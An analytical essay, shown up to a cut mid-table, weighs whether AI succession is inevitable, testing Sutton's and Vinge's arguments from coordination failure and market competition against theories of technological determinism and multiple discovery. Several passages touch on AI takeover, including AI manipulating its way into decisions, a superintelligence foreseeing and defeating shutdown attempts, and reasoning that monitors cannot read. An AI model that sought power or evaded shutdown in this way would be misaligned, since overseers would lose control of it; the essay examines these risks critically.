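# Coordination failure and market competition as grounds for thinking AI succession is inevitable

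## The argument that AI succession is inevitable, and what "inevitable" means

AI succession occurs when AI systems replace humans as the main decision-makers and the main holders of resources and power. It need not involve human extinction. Succession has taken place even if people live on in comfort, provided that AI systems own most capital, run most organisations and decide most policy questions.

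Forecasts of AI succession are older than the present AI industry. In *Mind Children* (1988, quoted at organism.earth), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected the human race to be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He thought people would have little say in this, and in a 1995 *Wired* interview (archived by Elon University) he likened progress to natural evolution, as something that happens to people whether they want it or not. By late 2026 the subject had reached general magazines. Marshall (2026) wrote in *Time*, in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines.

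Marshall claims only that succession "could" happen. The stronger claim is that it will happen whatever anyone does. That claim depends largely on two premises, that humanity cannot agree to stop and that competition rewards whoever hands the most work and power to AI.

Someone can accept this forecast and dislike it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI lab who expects humanity's permanent disempowerment once superintelligence arrives, "which we cannot stop at this point", and who adds that this is not the outcome he would choose. Approval of succession is called successionism, a term that *Alignment and succession* credits to Andrew Critch. The inevitability argument concerns succession in the sense of a future that humans no longer steer, which that essay distinguishes from a future with no humans left to experience it.

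### Sutton's four steps

The best-known short statement of the argument comes from Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, the training of systems by trial, error and reward. Sutton is no bystander. With a former student he has founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, as Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes. He set out the argument in September 2025 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*. In paraphrase, it runs:

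1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Sutton said that these four steps together make succession "sort of inevitable". A moment later he called the steps themselves "clear and sure to happen". Patel agreed with all four and with the conclusion, so he did not challenge Sutton on this point in the interview.

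Sutton predicts succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans". That prediction would come true if people with machine-enhanced minds held power, even though this would not be AI succession in the sense defined above. The difference matters because, as Torres (2026) points out in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, many technologists who want posthumans to take over want them to be transformed human beings, and reject replacement by AI. To get from Sutton's four steps to AI succession, one has to add the premise that augmented people will fail to keep up with AI. That may well be true, but Sutton does not argue for it.

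The steps also differ in kind. The claim that researchers will understand intelligence is a scientific forecast, and as of 2026 few people in the field doubt it. The claim that they will not stop at human level is a forecast about conduct, which is easily confused with the technical claim that nothing prevents AI from going further. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligence to be lethal, accepts the technical claim without reservation. It lists among its key points that there is no ceiling at human-level capabilities, but also that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. It therefore holds that AI can pass human level and that people can decide not to let it. Sutton's third step, that development will not stop at human level, thus depends on his first, that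 nobody is in a position to stop it.

Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 panel at which Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complained that people who discuss AI existential risk forget that history holds virtually no case of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton, also on the panel, agreed. This is consistent with the fourth and last step of his argument, since gaining power over others does not require killing them. But that step is open to doubt because intelligence and power go together much more closely between species than among humans. Humans dominate chimpanzees, but the cleverest humans do not dominate the rest, who have property law, police and the vote to protect them. Which comparison fits AI depends on whether AI systems stay inside human institutions or come to run them, and Sutton's fourth step does not establish which will happen.

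Vinge (1993) briefly stated both premises three decades earlier, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He considered whether humanity could avoid creating superhuman intelligence and answered that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". Progress would continue, he wrote, even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were deeply afraid of it, because every advance in automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantages that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He also argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less able than an unrestricted one, and that human competition would favour the more dangerous model.

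### Two arguments with their unstated premises

Neither Sutton nor Vinge stated every premise needed to conclude that AI succession is inevitable. With the missing premises added, their reasoning divides into two arguments, one from failure to agree and one from market competition.

The argument from failure to agree:

1. People can build AI that outdoes humans at whatever brings resources and power.
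2. Such AI gives its owner an advantage, so several developers have a reason to build it.
3. If one of them stops, the others carry on.
4. (Unstated) No agreement or law will bind everyone able to build it, for as long as they are able.
5. So somebody builds it.
6. (Unstated) Once it exists, neither its makers nor their governments keep control of it, and it comes to hold most resources and power.
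7. So AI succession occurs.

The argument from market competition:

1. AI systems become better or cheaper than people at most work, including most decisions.
2. Organisations that hand more of this to AI outperform those that hand over less.
3. Organisations that fall behind copy the leaders, shrink or close.
4. (Unstated) This holds all the way up: at no level does keeping a human in charge pay for itself.
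5. (Unstated) No law, tax, liability rule or custom changes what competition rewards.
6. (Unstated) People cannot in practice take back the control they give away like this.
7. So AI succession occurs.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* is similar to the market argument. It starts with the example of driving, where human control may soon be rare and a disadvantage. It then argues that AI systems will become much more competent at making decisions, so people will allocate to them most decisions "where competence matters", and humans will lose control of the future. AI Impacts adds that AI systems could also manipulate their way into decisions nobody gave them, but the market argument doesn't depend on this. It does depend on the qualification about competence, which leaves out some decisions. Voters choose a parliament, and a court seats a jury,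 for reasons other than finding the most competent decider. It is an open question how much power lies in such institutions, and how well they would hold out when everything around them runs on AI.

Some people inside the industry believe the market premise from experience. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee, writing as "roon", who holds that betting on the machine future has been the best predictor of success for any organisation in recent decades, and that organisations of every kind converge on "giving more of oneself to it". This is an insider's impression, and it covers decades in which the successful organisations bought tools that their staff then used. Their success shows that organisations benefit from adopting technology, but the argument requires that they also benefit from letting the technology make the decisions.

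The two arguments partly depend on each other. The market argument assumes that no law will change what competition rewards, usually because a country that regulates its firms would lose out to one that does not, which is itself a coordination failure. The argument from coordination failure reaches only the point where somebody has built the machine, and succession would then require either market competition or an outright seizure of power. If people can make and keep binding agreements about AI, both arguments are therefore weakened. If they cannot, defenders of the market argument must still show that competition rewards handing over decisions at every level.

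The computer scientist David Duvenaud accepts most of the mechanism but rejects the premise that nothing can change the rewards. He expects ordinary choices by employers and users to push people out of their place in the world, a process known as gradual disempowerment. But the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* reports that he does not think this outcome is inevitable, and that he proposes tracking AI's influence, regulating it, strengthening people's ability to organise, and learning how to steer a civilisation.

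### What "inevitable" can mean

Sutton went from "sort of inevitable" to "sure to happen" within a few sentences, but the second claim is much stronger. An argument with several doubtful premises rarely makes its conclusion certain. Suppose a reader gives each of five premises a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all five are true is 0.9^5, or about 59%. Succession might also come about some other way, so the reader's probability of succession should be at least 59%. That minimum makes succession likely, but it does not make resistance pointless.

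Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Sutton gave no date, and said his steps happen "eventually" and "over time". A claim without a date is easier to defend, because small chances add up. If the chance of succession is 1% every year, the total reaches 63% over a century and more than 99% over five centuries. But this depends on the yearly chance staying up. If it starts at 1% and halves every ten years, as it might if institutions for controlling AI improved, the total never exceeds about 18%. A long future is therefore not enough to show that succession will eventually happen, because the danger also has to persist.

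An outcome that is avoidable now can become unavoidable later. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the argument that humans will have "checkpoints" at which to intervene, and divides these into checkpoints before and after superintelligence exists. It argues that the later ones, such as shutting the system down or denying it resources, are unlikely to work because a superintelligence would anticipate the attempt. If that is right, "we cannot stop it" could become true once superintelligence exists, even if it is not true today.

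Delaying succession is also different from preventing it. A treaty that holds for thirty years and then collapses has not prevented succession, but it has given people thirty years to find better means of control or sign a better treaty. The objection that "you can only delay it" is therefore serious for someone who promises to prevent succession for good, but it hardly counts against someone who wants time.

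### Unavoidable for each, avoidable for all

The most important ambiguity is who is supposed to be unable to avoid succession. Suppose only ten firms can build superintelligence, and it will take five years if all ten work on it. If one firm stops, it loses its business and the other nine get there perhaps a month later. Each firm's manager can truthfully say that stopping would not prevent superintelligence, even though nobody would build it if all ten firms stopped.

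The fact that no firm can prevent AI succession by stopping alone does not show that the ten firms cannot prevent it together. Inferring the second claim from the first is a fallacy of composition, because what is true of each member of a group need not be true of the group. The inference is valid only with a further premise, that the ten will never all stop. This premise could be supported in several ways. An eleventh firm might enter as soon as the ten left, in which case stopping all ten would not be enough. The ten might all want to stop but be unable to verify one another's promises. Or they might be able to arrange a stop but choose not to, which would support the prediction that they won't stop but not the claim that they can't.

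If the ten firms would all rather stop, they are in a coordination failure. Each acts on its own incentives, and the result is an outcome they all like less than another they could reach together. A law can end a coordination failure among firms, because one legislature then makes the decision that ten managers could not make separately. There is some evidence that people at the labs see their position this way. Teslo, whom Mowshowitz quotes, told a reporter that some in San Francisco "want to be stopped by an external force" but feel unable to stop on their own. This is one observer's report about an unspecified number of unnamed people, but it describes people who believe they cannot avoid succession by acting alone and hope that it can still be avoided collectively.

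The term "coordination failure" applies only where the parties would rather stop, and not all of them would. Teslo reports that Elon Musk now speaks of humanity as a "biological bootloader" that will have succeeded if superintelligence reaches the stars (a bootloader is the small program that starts a larger one). Trust and verification will not bring a developer that wants succession into an agreement to stop, so the others would have to compel it. Distrust between rivals and a desire for succession are different obstacles to agreement, but writers on inevitability tend to pool the evidence for them.

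Vinge thought a ban would be futile because someone else would get there first. That is a good reason to expect one country's ban to fail. But he also claimed that progress would continue even if all governments were in deadly fear of it, and if all of them acted on that fear together, it is hard to say who the "someone else" would be. He needs to add that the governments could not trust each other, or that people could build the technology without any government noticing. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, agrees in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that developers can generally get round a local prohibition by moving, but he concludes that the prohibition has to be international. He thinks it could work because the only known way to make powerful general AI requires truly massive computation, which is difficult to hide. Vinge and Aguirre disagree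 about whether states can reach and enforce a common rule.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with Sutton on the same point. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, he does not accept "that humans will always be unable to coordinate". He is not otherwise optimistic. In December 2026, he wrote that he knew of only one plan that avoided handing control to AI without being at least as bad, which was to refrain from building superintelligent AI.

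### What would count as evidence

Each new AI capability makes it harder to doubt the premise that people can build superintelligence, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they could agree not to. It could make agreement less likely by increasing the expected rewards of building superintelligence, or more likely by frightening governments into acting.

The premise that no binding agreement will form and last gains support from every case in which rivals all said they wanted restraint but failed to achieve it, or signed an agreement and then cheated on a large scale. It gains more if the cost of building dangerous AI falls so far that thousands of groups can afford it. Cases in which competitors gave up something profitable or militarily useful for decades count against it, especially if the competitors distrusted each other. If one developer stopped first and others followed,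 that would be a small but direct counterexample to the belief that one firm's restraint changes nothing.

One way to test the premise that competition rewards handing decisions to AI is to compare organisations in the same trade that use equally good AI, where some keep a person in charge of important decisions and others do not. If the organisations without a person in charge steadily take customers from the rest, that supports the premise. If the organisations that keep a person in charge also keep their customers, perhaps because insurers, courts or customers want someone who answers for mistakes, then the market rewards using AI but not putting it in charge. The related claim that no rule can change this is weaker if strict rules have survived foreign competition in any industry, and stronger if several countries loosen their AI rules to keep up with their neighbours.

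To test whether people can take back control, organisations could switch to manual operation for a week and see what breaks. If a bank can't run without its AI systems and has no staff left who know how to run it manually, it may have given those systems power rather than just tasks.

AI developers' claims that succession is inevitable deserve less weight than they usually get. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, treats the inevitability of superintelligence as a narrative that technology leaders promote along with the idea that only they can keep humanity safe from it. Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, argues less cynically that the risks of AI are painful to think about, and that believing replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves the tension. Neither point shows that the belief is false, since people can believe true things for bad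 reasons. But if each of ten firms keeps building because its managers are sure the other nine will, the belief in inevitability helps keep them from stopping.

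## Technological determinism and the thesis that technology runs itself

The argument for inevitability from coordination failure depends on the claim that rivals will not reach a binding agreement, and the one from market competition depends on the claim that they will copy whoever gets ahead. The older idea that technology follows a course of its own would make both claims unnecessary. If it is right, AI succession might lie on that course whether or not rivals trust each other.

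Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The autonomous technology thesis holds that technological systems escape human direction even though humans build and run them. The two are separable, because technology could escape human direction without developing toward any particular outcome.

### The steam-mill and the market

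The best-known modern discussion of determinism is *Do Machines Make History?*, by the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967). It begins with Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord, and the steam-mill a society with an industrial capitalist. Heilbroner read this as claiming both that technologies arrive in a fixed order and that each one imposes a certain kind of society.

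Heilbroner thought technologies appear in a roughly fixed order because every machine depends on earlier knowledge and industries. Hero of Alexandria built a steam-powered toy in antiquity, but nobody could build a useful steam engine until workshops could cast large iron cylinders accurately. Heilbroner also cited how often several inventors make the same discovery at about the same time.

Heilbroner's claim about society was narrower than Marx's. He argued that a technology needs a particular workforce and kind of supervision. Craftsmen could work a hand-mill at home and on their own hours, while a steam-mill needed workers who came to the factory and kept to its schedule. But the Soviet Union ran much the same machines as the capitalist countries and called itself socialist. Heilbroner concluded that the computer would certainly produce "the technician and the bureaucrat", but that nobody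 could say whether it would also produce the capitalist or the commissar.

Applying this to AI, one might predict from what the systems can do that offices will need few clerks and some people to check results. But one could not predict from this who will own the systems or have the authority to overrule them, which is what the claim of AI succession is about.

Heilbroner also did not think that technology had always driven history. Interchangeable parts failed to catch on in France and England, then succeeded in America, where the government supported them and labour was expensive. In his view, technology comes to feel like an outside force when market forces determine what people invent and adopt, and public control is weak. He therefore called determinism a problem of one historical period, which would last until societies had far more public control over technology. Citing Heilbroner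 to show that people cannot control AI reverses his argument, because he treated the lack of control as a cause of determinism.

### Self-augmenting technique, drift and reverse adaptation

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made a much broader claim in *The Technological Society* (1954). By "technique" he meant every method that people adopt for its efficiency, including ways of managing an office or running a campaign. He held that technique is self-augmenting, with each improvement supplying materials and problems for the next. As a result, he argued, technique grows at an increasing rate without anyone planning the whole, and a civilisation cannot reverse it. Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, finds nothing mysterious in self-augmentation, which he takes to describe the daily work of thousands of scientists and engineers. He denies that it makes any outcome inevitable in an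 absolute sense.

The scientists Winner cites had different reasons for carrying on. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had the familiar worry about rivals. He wrote in 1947 that holding back his new science of cybernetics would only leave it to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". The physicist Robert Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that he had found the hydrogen bomb easy to oppose while the design was poor, but that by 1951 the design was "technically so sweet" that he thought one had to build it. The appeal of a solved problem would remain even if every rival disappeared, so it gives the inevitability argument some support that competition does not. That support is limited, because a scientist who finds a design irresistible still needs somebody to pay for it, and the funder may not find it irresistible.

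Ellul also argued that choice becomes automatic once people judge methods only by measured efficiency. He wrote that a person "can decide only in favor of the technique that gives the maximum efficiency", and that a machine could do the same. A manager who replaces an analyst with an AI system whenever the system scores higher on a test fits this description, and a short program that reads the scores could make the same decision. But efficiency depends on what people choose to measure. A hospital can measure cost per patient, survival or complaints, and each measure may favour a different system. The process is not automatic as long as people choose the measure on grounds other than efficiency.

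They might stop doing so through what Winner calls reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. In his example from American schooling in the 1970s, computers could score multiple-choice entrance exams but not essays, and an official of the testing organisation reported teachers' warnings that schools would stop valuing writing if the exam did not require it. A company that hands customer service to AI might similarly come to define good service as the number of complaints closed per hour, because the system can raise that number. This matters for AI succession because people now keep some decisions for themselves for reasons other than competence. If they gradually redefine those decisions as tasks with a score, they also lose their reasons for keeping a person in charge.

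Winner preferred the term "technological drift" to determinism for the overall process. Innovations interact in ways that no person or institution anticipated, and the people they harm often organise too late because they recognise a loss only after it has happened. Illustrators began suing the makers of AI image generators in 2023, when millions of people were already using the tools. Drift plausibly describes how AI has spread so far, but Winner wrote that the currents of innovation lead toward "highly uncertain destinations". If he is right, AI succession could happen without anyone deciding on it, but so could many other outcomes, so drift gives no reason to expect succession in particular.

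### How strong a determinism does "inevitable" need?

The political scientist Bruce Bimber tried to clear up the vocabulary in an essay of 1990, *Three Faces of Technological Determinism*. He found that writers used the word for three different claims:

- **Norm-based:** people let technology have its way because they judge everything by efficiency and stop debating their goals.
- **Unintended consequences:** technology has effects that nobody foresaw or can control.
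- **Law-like:** given the laws of nature and the present state of technology, only one future is possible, whatever people want or believe.

Ellul's theory is mainly about norms, and Winner's idea of drift is about unintended consequences. Bimber thought that only the law-like claim deserved the name of technological determinism, because people can change their norms and a process with many unexpected results is hardly determined. Heilbroner's fixed order comes closest to a law, but he claimed it only for societies that want to develop productive technology.

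Calling AI succession inevitable in the strict sense requires something like a law, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil has offered one. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off but holds that its successors improve faster, so progress as a whole stays exponential. He traces this "law of accelerating returns" back to the Big Bang and forward to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s.

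A curve of this kind summarises what happened while people kept investing and inventing, so it cannot show what would happen if they stopped. Such curves are also unreliable forecasts even when nobody tries to interfere. In 2005, Kurzweil's critic Theodore Modis fitted a levelling-off curve to internet adoption and expected it to settle at about 72%, but the figure for the United States has since passed 90%.

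Fisher and Severini report that in 1983 Vinge declared the singularity inevitable and said that the process leading to it was "not important". In his 1993 paper, he added a process, the human desire for competitive advantage. His case then depended on how rivals behave as well as on a trend in technology.

### Dafoe's mechanism: competition does the selecting

The political scientist Allan Dafoe made competition the basis of a general theory in 2015. Scholars mostly used "technological determinism" as a term of dismissal, he noted, and he thought the idea would be worth keeping if someone could say what does the determining. He called his answer military–economic adaptationism. It can be set out in five steps:

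1. Societies differ in the technologies they use and in the institutions they build around them.
2. Some of these combinations produce more wealth or military power than others.
3. Societies with the more effective combinations outgrow or conquer the rest, or the rest copy them to avoid this.
4. Effective combinations therefore spread, even among people who dislike them.
5. Over time, competition leaves societies only a narrow range of paths, and technology appears to have chosen the path.

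This works like natural selection and does not require technology to have a will or purpose. Dafoe treats it as a special case of a wider selection theory, which also allows for cases where society has more influence.

He also limits where it applies, above all by the scale of analysis. Someone who studies one invention over ten years will see people arguing and choosing, while someone who studies continents over centuries will see the effective technologies spread. Compound growth explains the difference. Suppose two societies start with equal economies, and the one that adopts a technology grows by 3% a year while the one that refuses it grows by 2%. After ten years the adopter's economy is only 10% larger, a gap the other society can easily live with, but after a century it is about 2.7 times as large.

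The mechanism also works only if the societies are in contact and the difference in efficiency is large enough to threaten the one that falls behind. Distance, allies or an enforceable agreement can protect a less efficient society.

AI could make selection faster. If adopters of AI grew by 10% a year and others by 2%, the adopters would reach the same 2.7-fold lead in about thirteen years. A country that refused AI could then feel the pressure within a few electoral terms. If the growth gap turns out to be close to that large, this is a serious point in favour of the market argument.

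Dafoe argues that technology is hard to refuse because rivals compete and cannot agree to stop. The inevitability argument already uses both of those premises, so his account does not add a third. It would be double counting to say that AI succession will happen because nations cannot coordinate, because markets reward automation, and because history shows that nobody can stop technology. Determinists can still use the historical record as evidence of how strong competition is. But if people found a way to restrain the competition, Dafoe's mechanism would no longer operate.

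The theory also leaves open which uses of AI will survive competition. Competition favours whatever combination of machines and institutions is most effective, whether or not it is good for people. Whether humans stay in command of armies and companies therefore depends on whether these do best under human command or are made slower and weaker by it.

### The constructionist reply

Many historians and sociologists of technology reject determinism altogether. Smith reports in *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994) that those who closely study the origins of technologies generally regard them as social products that democracies can control. Their position, social constructionism, holds that people with different interests determine what a technology becomes.

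The standard example is the bicycle, which the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied in the 1980s. Athletic young men of the 1870s liked the high-wheeled model because it was fast and daring, while women and older riders thought it dangerous. Makers tried many designs before the low "safety" bicycle prevailed. Inventors first offered air-filled tyres as a cure for vibration, and racing cyclists accepted them only when they proved faster. People at the time disagreed about what a good bicycle was, and the line of progress from worse bicycles to better ones appears only in hindsight. *Critical Constructivism* concludes more generally that scholars may no longer assume a technology follows a single track and deduce its social effects from that.

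Institutions shape technology as much as designers and users do. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, recounts a case that Winner described in 1980. Researchers at the University of California had developed a mechanical tomato harvester that suited large farms, and the tomato industry lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. A farm workers' organisation sued over the use of tax money for such research. Many people dismissed the objectors as enemies of technology, but a public university had chosen what to fund. Winner concluded that people have the most freedom when a technology is new, before equipment, investment and habit fix the early choices.

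People face the same kinds of choice with AI, and facts about neural networks don't settle them. A developer decides whether an AI agent must wait for approval before it spends money, a customer can insist on dealing with a person, and a court decides who pays when the agent makes a mistake.

A determinist can grant all this and still say that the choices affect only details. The constructionists' own examples give this view some support. The essay *technological inevitability* (2008) cites two technologies that never reached their potential, the water mill in the ancient world and Betamax, Sony's format for home video. But water mills later spread across Europe, and households that did not buy Betamax bought its rival VHS. People decided when mills would spread and which video format would win, but both mills and home video still came into use.

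Winner later lost patience with the constructionists, writing about 25 years ago that their concepts were useful for reconstructing past choices but seemed "distinctly impotent" for matters still to be decided. The historian G. Pascal Zachary quotes him in *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026).

The dispute over AI succession therefore depends on whether human authority is a detail or part of the broad outline. Machines doing most calculation is surely part of the outline by now. The constructionists have a good case that legal authority is different, since countries with the same technology have lived under very different governments. Yet if Dafoe is right, institutions also face selection, and a form of authority that sacrifices enough wealth or military strength will not last among unrestrained rivals. The answer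 then depends on how much a society gives up by keeping people in charge, which neither side can settle by general theory.

### When people believe it is inevitable

Belief in determinism can have effects even if determinism is false. Fisher and Severini argue that people who expect AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across many tasks) have a strong reason to build it first, and that each one's effort confirms the others' expectations. They conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Writing in January 2025, they considered the arrival of AGI very uncertain. Progress since then has weakened that doubt, but their point about belief does not depend on how uncertain AGI is.

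The atomic bomb is a precedent for racing against a misjudged rival. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, mostly written by the physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt of powerful new bombs and drew attention to German interest in uranium. The warning helped set off the Manhattan Project, which aimed to beat Germany to the bomb. As Zachary points out in Technology and Society, the Germans never mounted a sustained effort. Someone would probably have built a bomb eventually, but the mistaken belief about Germany did much to determine who built it and when.

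Like fears, promises about a technology can make it more likely to arrive. Such promises attract money, talent and legitimacy. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared two essays from the autumn of 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman runs OpenAI and Amodei runs Anthropic, competing companies with different attitudes to risk. Barkett nevertheless found that both men presented AGI as the next stage of history and their own kind of firm as indispensable to it. Barkett relied on close reading, which cannot show whether the essays persuaded anyone.

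Leach looked for the same belief among lawmakers in six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, ten of them from the technology industry. Leach classified the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages of testimony into recurring themes. Industry witnesses often expressed three ideas that senators shared: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead because they carry American values.

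William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia told the senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a proposed pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the situation to a gold rush. Leach infers that the belief in inevitability led senators to treat any slowing of AI as impossible.

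The evidence for that inference is thin. Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker, at least, did not get the genie metaphor from Dally. Blumenthal doubted that a pause would happen, but in the same year he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of powerful AI models to have a licence, so he evidently did not think regulation was futile. Leach illustrates the themes with representative quotations but does not test whether they changed anyone's vote. Talk of AI as an outside force does not always stop people from acting. Zachary counts Senator Bernie Sanders among the determinists, yet Sanders responds to AI by proposing a 32-hour week and higher taxes on the wealthy.

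Leach observes that industry witnesses called AI unstoppable but also said that heavy regulation would stop innovation. Both claims can be true only if they mean that American regulation would stop American companies while others carried on. On that reading, the claim that AI is unstoppable is a prediction that countries will not act together, rather than a law of technology.

A self-fulfilling prophecy can make a forecast of succession more accurate, but it also counts against the claim that succession is inevitable. If every major developer believes that AGI is coming and builds it for that reason, then AGI probably is coming, but the outcome would have been different if the developers had believed something else. Bank runs work this way. Depositors rush to withdraw because they expect others to, and a sound bank can fail as a result. Runs became rare after the United States introduced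 federal deposit insurance in 1933, because depositors, though as self-interested as before, no longer had a reason to fear each other's withdrawals.

Developers' beliefs are harder to change, since no insurer can compensate a country for losing a race. Developers would need good evidence that their rivals had stopped. The comparison also leaves out developers who would continue even if everyone else stopped, whether for profit or because they want succession.

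## Whether technologies arrive in a fixed order

Heilbroner believed that technologies arrive in a roughly fixed order, but he still thought that societies could bring them under public control. Three founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, see less room for control and welcome that. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever it chooses now. They compare civilisation to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people obstruct it. If they are right, an agreement to restrain AI can change little except when it arrives.

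### The tech tree argument

In strategy games, a "tech tree" is a chart of the inventions a player needs before making others. Barnett and colleagues hold that real technology has such a tree, and that people discover it rather than design it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Each invention depends on earlier ones.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention, and often several people do so independently.
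3. Societies that have no contact with each other arrive at the same basic technologies, which suggests that a problem often has only one efficient solution.
4. People's choices therefore affect when a technology arrives, but not whether it does.

Heilbroner had already argued for the first two steps, but Barnett and colleagues add examples of repeated invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers at the patent office for nearly the same telephone. Barnett and colleagues also estimate, from the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia, that enough computing power to train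 a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

One argument for convergence uses a comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish. Their ancestors had been separated for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, yet both peoples had irrigation, street grids, the concept of zero, currency, tax officials and professional armies.

The authors conclude that AI will eventually do virtually all human jobs. Their argument also relies on the claims that bans fail against technologies with overwhelming advantages and that autonomous agents will outcompete tools, neither of which follows from the tech tree. Even full automation would not be AI succession, since people could in principle own and direct the machines that do all the work.

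### Dependence leaves many orders open

Luke Drago, co-founder of a company that builds AI for individual users, wrote a section-by-section reply called *Technocalvinism*. He grants that inventions depend on earlier ones but denies that this settles their order. He points out that nobody can develop cyberdefence before computer networks, but that nothing requires tools for attack to come before tools for defence.

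Prerequisites still leave much of the order open. Suppose two independent lines of research each have three inventions that must come in sequence. The six inventions can then appear in 20 different orders. Metalworking and writing don't require each other, and historically they arrived in different orders in different regions. People in the Near East smelted copper more than a thousand years before anyone there wrote, while Mesoamericans wrote roughly a thousand years before they worked metal.

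Drago's best-known counterexample is the wheel. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but not on carts, although the Maya built paved causeways, one of them more than sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. The llamas are weak evidence, because Inca roads often climbed mountains by stairways. The wheelbarrow is a better example. Europeans had used carts for thousands of years but seem to have done without wheelbarrows until the Middle Ages.

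He also cites Roman concrete, which builders stopped making and nobody fully understood again for nearly two millennia. This counts against the idea that a useful technique soon reappears after it is lost. But modern builders have other concretes that serve most of the same purposes. The convergence that Barnett and colleagues describe is therefore easier to defend for broad functions, such as building in durable artificial stone, than for particular designs.

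Too few societies developed in isolation to establish a law, and although the Aztecs and Spanish shared some technologies, the Aztecs lacked iron, guns and ocean-going ships. Isolated societies are also a poor guide to AI developers, who read each other's papers and hire each other's staff. Repeated invention by people who share a body of knowledge is a much closer comparison.

### What multiple discovery shows

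The sociologist Robert Merton made repeated invention a subject of study. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that the history of science records thousands of cases of researchers independently making similar discoveries. Two years earlier he had proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", even those that appear to have a single author. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives one of his examples, the chemist Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until others made them again.

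A list of such cases cannot show how common they are. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, collects attempts to measure this. Clancy estimates from a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics that a research project had about a 2.5% chance of being beaten to publication. In structural biology, where a central database records nearly every protein model, 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017 had more than one independent discoverer. The figure for patents was far lower. If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea stays at 2–3% a year, an idea that its discoverer drops would still have a 54–67% chance of being unpublished after twenty years.

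Clancy's low average rates come mostly from minor inventions. Important ones are rediscovered more often, because more people pursue an idea when they can see that it matters. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley reports that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies found nearly simultaneous inventors for almost all of them. Clancy calculates that if the yearly chance of rediscovery is 10%, the chance that nobody finds the idea in twenty years falls to 12%. He concludes that the main trunk of science and technology is robust, but the positions of the "branches and twigs" are not.

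This supports Barnett and colleagues on a point that matters for AI succession. Everyone in the field can see that highly capable AI would be important, and many well-funded groups are pursuing it, so it would probably make little difference if any one of them disappeared. Which branch AI development follows may still matter a great deal. For example, capable AI might reason in ordinary written language or in a form nobody can read, and people could monitor the first kind more easily.

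Barnett and colleagues quote Merton in support of their view but do not mention a condition he attached. Merton wrote that the inevitability of discoveries "holds only under certain, still poorly identified, conditions", because historians know who solved a problem but rarely how many others were trying. He warned that if funders progressively reduced the number of people working on a problem, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a time. He was arguing against cuts to duplicated research, but his reasoning applies equally to a government that wants to prevent a discovery.

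Suppose each team working on a problem has a 10% chance of solving it within ten years, independently of the others. With *n* teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^*n*:

| Teams at work | Chance that somebody succeeds |
|---|---|
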